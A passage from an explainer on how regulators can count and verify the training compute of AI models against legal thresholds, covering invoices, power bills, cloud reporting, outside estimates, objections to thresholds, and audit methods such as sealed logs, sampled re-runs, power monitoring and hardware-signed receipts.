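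The model's training compute would be far above the European threshold and just below the American ones. It would pass 10^25 operations after about 13 days of training, so if Sarvam intends to sell the model in Europe, it should notify the Commission before training starts.

### Records a non-specialist can check

An accountant can check the number of chip-hours against a cloud invoice. Inc42 also reports that the government's subsidised price is less than ₹100 an hour, which implies a full price below ₹167. If that price applied to Sarvam's chips, its bill of ₹246.71 crore covered at least 14.8 million chip-hours, about 83% of what the cluster could supply in six months. The published figure may be a budget, so the accountant should ask for the final invoice.

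Electricity bills can show whether the chips were busy. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Sarvam's allocation would therefore draw about 5.7 megawatts and use 25 gigawatt-hours in six months. Idle chips use much less, so a bill for a third of that amount would suggest that many chips had stood idle or never arrived.

If a company owns its chips, officials can compare its purchase records with the seller's delivery records. They can also check building permits, grid connection agreements and permits for backup generators, which often state how much power a site can use. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about four days and 10^26 in about 40 days.

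These documents show the most training a company could have done, but not what it actually computed. The invoice for a chip can be the same whether the chip trains a model or answers customers' questions. The company may also have altered its records, a problem that signed logs and checks built into chips are meant to address. Until those are available, an official should get at least one record from another source, such as the electricity supplier.

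### Cloud providers as reporters

Cloud providers, which rent out chips, already hold much of the information needed to count a model's compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments require these companies to keep records of large AI customers and report to regulators, much as banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The providers could also protect models from theft, check customers' statements and cut off customers who break the rules.

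A cloud provider knows from its billing system who rented the chips and for how long. From basic data on how the hardware behaves, it can probably also tell whether the customer was training a large model or serving users, and estimate the compute. It would need access to the customer's code and data to see what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a safety test. The basic information may be enough for a compute threshold. The AI Office could compare a cloud provider's report with the notifications it has received from companies, and write to any company in the report that hasn't sent one.

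India could already make such a comparison. Yotta Data Services supplied Sarvam's chips, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, and the government paid part of the bill. Yotta and the ministry should therefore each have their own records, and an auditor could ask both how many chip-hours Sarvam used.

The proposal works less well when a developer owns its chips. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and Sarvam plans to start renting out computing power itself. Heim and colleagues want reporting duties to cover a company's internal use too, so that it can't avoid these duties by claiming it has no customer. But the company would be reporting on itself, and the regulator would lose the independent record that makes the proposal attractive. Officials would have to rely more on chip sellers and electricity suppliers.

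A developer that rents compute could also split its work between two providers so that neither sees enough to reach the reporting threshold. To detect this, a regulator has to receive reports of usage below the threshold and add them up for each customer. Developers might also move to countries without reporting duties. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international cooperation essential, so a small state would find this scheme difficult to introduce alone.

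### Estimates from outside

Governments can get some figures without requesting records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates the training compute of hundreds of models. It uses the same two formulas, filling in missing numbers from technical papers, press reports and what it knows about similar models. If it has no information about the hardware or the training data, it may infer compute from a model's test scores, which is much less reliable because some companies get better scores than others from the same compute.

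Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That figure follows from press reports of roughly 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at about a third of their peak speed, and also from reported numbers for the model's active parameters and training tokens. Both sets of numbers came largely from the same leak, and OpenAI never confirmed them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

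Epoch expects its most confident estimates to be within a factor of three of the true figure, its middle grade within a factor of ten, and its speculative ones within a factor of 30. Even if one of its most confident estimates is 2 × 10^25 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, a range that includes the European threshold. A government could reasonably question a company because of such an estimate, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

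Outsiders know least about the leading closed models of 2026, which matter most to regulators. Their developers have generally not published the models' size or the amount of training data, and reliable public estimates are lacking. An outsider can often do little more than estimate the capacity of the company's data centres, which may leave a gap as wide as Sarvam's.

### Objections to compute thresholds

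Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later using about 1.3 × 10^24, and the AI Office might not learn of the new model because it would fall below the threshold.

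Sarvam's own tests offer some support for this. By the first formula, Sarvam 105B needed less than a quarter of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the main training of its R1 model. Yet Sarvam reports that its model beat a 2025 version of R1 on mathematics and web search, but did worse on programming. The comparison is only suggestive, because Sarvam chose the tests and published the results itself.

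Heim and Koessler accept that the link between compute and ability weakens over time, but they expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

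A second objection concerns training after the main run. According to Heim and Koessler, such training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, although it usually took only about 1% of the compute of the main run. They recommended leaving this compute out of the count because the amount was small and hard to measure. The Commission decided to include it, which now looks like the better choice. In 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run, so counting only the main run would have missed about half the total.

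The Commission's rules leave a gap when a company trains a very large model for internal use and then trains a smaller one to imitate it. The company must count the compute that generated the large model's private answers towards the smaller model's total, but not the compute that trained the large model. The smaller model can therefore gain abilities from a model above 10^25 operations while staying well below the threshold.

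Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. A model that can reason for an hour may solve problems that it fails in a minute, so two customers could get very different performance from the same model. Only tests that allow the model plenty of computing can reveal this difference.

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only be a first filter. Officials should use it to choose which models to examine, then use evaluations to decide what safeguards each model needs. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, because a company with a harmless model loses some time and money but can still sell it. But officials may never examine dangerous models below the threshold, so the answer is weaker there. Heim also has an interest in the debate, since he and Epoch's Jaime Sevilla helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues,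 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre.

Under European law, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which a company can count without knowing how its model works. A government could require companies to report any model that passes a million users in the country, regardless of its training compute.

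## Checking that compute records are true: signed logs, repeated computation and chip-level proofs

Invoices and electricity bills can't prove what a company's chips computed. Researchers have designed stricter checks, mostly for use between rival states that expect each other to cheat. A national regulator can use these checks more easily, because it can enter a company's buildings and punish the company for refusing.

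Shavit (2023) set out the basic plan in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save evidence of what they were training, and inspectors would compare it with the owner's account. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubted that the chips' own security would hold, so they gave a larger role to separate devices in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

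The owner of an imaginary data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips says that between January and March it used no more than 10^25 operations to train any model. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations in those 90 days, so the owner could have exceeded that limit.

### Listing the chips

The auditor starts with a list of chips, because the later checks cover only the chips on it. The auditor picks entries at random, finds those chips and compares their serial numbers with the list. Then the auditor picks chips from the racks and looks for them on the list, which can reveal chips the owner left out. Cameras can show whether anyone moves chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could start inspections like this immediately if they had access to the buildings.

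The owner may have more chips in another building. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make the most advanced ones, but it is harder for the millions already sold. A ministry acting alone would also need the chip maker's sales records.

Employees can help fill this gap. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a company would struggle to hide a project of that size from everyone who might report it. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

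### Sealing the records

Before choosing what to check, the auditor has to stop the owner from rewriting the records. In Shavit's plan, software built into each chip copies, at random moments, the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the auditor gets a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the model but will no longer match the copy if anyone alters it. The owner must also keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

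Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine about 771 chips a year, out of 100,000, for a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. The same formula gives about a dozen chips a month for the imaginary data centre. (This allows for the fact that the formula only promises to catch runs at least twice as large as the limit entered in it.)

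However, many chips sold before 2023 lacked the security features this plan needs. For now, an auditor could ask the owner to submit a fingerprint of its ordinary logs every day. This would let the auditor detect later changes to the logs, but not entries that were false when written.

### Re-running a sample

To find false entries, the auditor divides the declared work into segments, each running from one saved version of the model to the next. After the owner has sealed the records, the auditor chooses some segments at random, repeats the computation and compares the results. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor re-runs *k* of them, then:

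chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false and the auditor re-runs 300, the chance is about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 32% | 8 |

The last row applies to an owner who hides a run of 10^25 operations entirely behind false entries, because such a run would take up about 32% of the data centre's capacity. Eight re-runs would probably expose a lie that large, and a bigger sample would help catch smaller ones.

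The number of re-runs hardly depends on how much work the owner declares, so the auditor can save money by using short segments. If the auditor divides the quarter's 21.6 million chip-hours into 100,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes about 65,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100 chips could finish in 27 days. At the price implied by Sarvam's reported bill, the re-runs would cost about $100,000.

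The calculation assumes that the choice is random, honest work is repeatable, the list of chips is complete and a re-run always exposes a false segment. If a re-run exposes one only half the time, 300 re-runs give a 78% chance instead of 95%. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might forge results that pass a re-run, and they list better tests for such forgeries as an open research problem.

Repeating a training run may not give exactly the same result, even if the company reported the run honestly. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Training involves so many additions that these differences can add up and give two runs of the same work different results.

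The proposed answer is to accept results that differ by no more than a set margin. Short segments help because the differences have less time to grow. The auditor can find a suitable margin by running the same honest segment several times, but a wide margin makes forgery easier. If 1% of honest segments still fall outside the chosen margin, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms, so the auditor should repeat a failed segment and ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

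The auditor also needs the owner's model and data, which are among the owner's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the re-runs on a small cluster that both sides guard. The auditor would supply and operate the computers, while the owner would watch the people using them and control everything that left the room. The auditor might take away only a list of passes and failures. Nobody has yet shown that such an arrangement works for AI against a determined government.

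### Adding up the hours

The auditor can now total the checked work and compare it with what the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. The accounts for the imaginary data centre might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model with 7.2 × 10^24 operations | 5.0 million | Re-run sample |
| Serving customers | 9.0 million | Power readings and a sample of answers |
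| Experiments and failed runs | 3.0 million | Re-run sample |
| Idle or under repair | 1.6 million | Electricity bills and fault reports |
| Unknown | 3.0 million | None |

At 40% of peak speed, the unknown hours leave room for about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half the limit. But the owner could have used them to continue training the declared model, taking it past the limit to 1.15 × 10^25. To rule this out, the auditor has to reduce the unknown hours to about 1.9 million, or fewer if the chips could have used a faster number format. The auditor should also add any remaining unknown hours to the next quarter's total, since three quarters with 3 million each would leave room for a separate model of 1.3 × 10^25.

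An owner may also declare the wrong number of operations, such as 10^25 for work that used 1.5 × 10^25. Redundant operations make such errors hard to detect. For example, training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. These repeats leave the finished model essentially unchanged, so the auditor can reproduce the model without learning how many operations the owner performed. An owner could claim that repeats took up a third of the chips' time and use that time for hidden training.

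Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the declared work should take and how much power it should use. If the owner says a segment took 30 hours and the auditor repeats it in 20 on the same number of chips, the owner has to explain the other ten. There may be an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software, which the auditor can check by timing the owner's actual code.

### Telling training from other work

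An auditor who wants to repeat the computation behind customers' answers needs the customers' questions. It may be enough instead to show that the chips recorded as serving customers weren't training a model. During training, many chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, often about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern.

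Four experiments tested whether software can tell the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used sensors built into the chips. The owner's software could falsify those readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a separate probe around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated one meter for a whole building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a single chip, but trained the software only on permitted work and had it raise an alarm at anything else.

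| Experiment | Result without disguise | Result when the owner disguises training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated building | At least 96% caught; 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day; 0.1% false alarms |
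| Kimpson, one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings caught |

A false alarm rate of 3.06% would flag about 300 of the data centre's 10,000 chips at any moment, even if none were training. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 3,200 chips for the whole 90 days. Even if the software detected only 43% of these, the number of flagged chips would rise to almost 1,600. The auditor should therefore monitor the total rather than react to each flagged chip. This works less well if an unusual but legitimate program triggers false alarms on every chip that runs it.

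Kimpson's results are the best in the table, but they come from one chip and a small model. His method also needs a recording of permitted work made on the owner's hardware. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without warning. Testing the software on known training exposes some of these failures, but not all. The auditor therefore needs to control what the chip runs during the recording.

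The building meter would be the easiest to install, and it needs only two readings a second. In small training experiments, the most effective way to hide from it required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. But Kimpson and colleagues relied on a simulation and had no measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and everyday use may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already makes this harder, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does for customers. An auditor who counted that time as customer service would underestimate the training compute.

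Network traffic is another clue, since chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate questions. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record a sample of this traffic, though the most thorough versions would require redesigned equipment. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the traffic by giving each group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, which could carry text to customers but would be too slow for efficient training with other groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The ministry would not have to interpret any signals, though someone would still have to inspect the cables.

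### Receipts and protected hardware

Chips could also report their own work. Each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign receipts stating which code and data produced a model. Anyone with the matching public key could detect a forged or altered receipt. If the chip also numbered its receipts, a gap in the numbers would show that the owner had deleted one.

Some of the technology needed to check compute records exists. Nvidia and other companies have built or announced chips with "confidential computing", which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing their data to one another. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But today's chips don't produce a complete record of what they do.

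The owner also has the chips for years, and if it extracts a key, it can sign false receipts. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and they doubt that current chips could withstand a determined attacker. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips for damage, because most physical attacks leave marks.

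Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious defence, which is to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can examine everything entering or leaving the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the cryptographic keys and could also destroy the chip. The second processors in a data centre could combine their records and report that a model had used fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the model or the exact figure. An AAL-4 audit would need this kind of evidence.

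Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the approach is feasible, but expect early versions may have weaker security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the approach as at an early design stage.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 |
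|---|---|
| Counting chips, checking sales records, installing cameras | Usable now |
| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Usable now |
| Sealing ordinary logs | Usable now, but the entries may be false |
| Re-running declared work | Possible now with a cooperative owner; secure clusters and better tests for forgery still need work |
| Measuring power | Ready for trials on existing chips, but too new to prove a violation |
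| Recording network traffic | Partial versions could fit existing equipment; thorough ones need new hardware |
| Complete receipts signed by chips | Would probably need new chips |
| Sealed enclosures with a second processor | Needs new protective hardware, which might fit existing chips |

### Whom a ministry still has to trust

A ministry without specialists can't tell whether the second processor does what its designers claim. Petrie and colleagues want every design to be public so that anyone can examine it. This helps a small state if rivals such as the United States and China have both examined the device, since each would have reason to expose a weakness that favoured the other. It helps less if a weakness would benefit both. Independent reviewers may be hard to find because the field is small. Gabriel Kulp, for example, co-wrote the RAND paper, one of the power experiments and a report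 on hardware checks.

The chip maker is harder to replace. It builds the chip, usually approves its basic software and may know of faults that nobody else has found. Its home government could also pressure it, as the US government did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from Britain. A ministry can reduce this risk by comparing the chip's receipts with readings from a power meter bought from another company.

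The ministry must also trust whoever runs the check. A careless or bribed auditor could re-run only the segments that the owner recommended, or report a pass without running anything. The ministry can choose the segments by rolling dice in public after the owner has sealed its records. It can also pay a university to prepare 20 false segments and mix them in with the real ones, since an auditor who passes all 20 isn't doing the job properly.

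### The danger of surveillance

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, acknowledge that governments could use these mechanisms to spy on citizens and suppress lawful activity. A record that proves how a company trained a model could also show which customer used it and for what. If chips need an official licence to run, a government could shut down a company it dislikes.

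Supporters reply that the checks need to cover only the largest data centres. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so the rules could exempt phones and home computers. But millions of people send their questions to those few chips, so exempting their phones doesn't protect their conversations. Petrie and colleagues also want governments to be able to update the rules as risks change, and a later government could use that power to monitor more kinds of work.

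Some designs limit this danger. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly control the rules, so that no single government could change them. Baker and colleagues describe a licence system in which inspectors could see each licence but not refuse it. The program that checks the records can also be limited to fixed answers, such as yes or no, which leaves little room to smuggle out a customer's data.

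A building meter that takes two readings a second may detect a large training run but is very unlikely to reveal what a customer typed. Faster probes on individual chips pose a greater risk to confidentiality. Gargiulo and Kulp report that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover details of the models running on them. A regulator that needs to know only whether a data centre is training a large model should try the building meter first.
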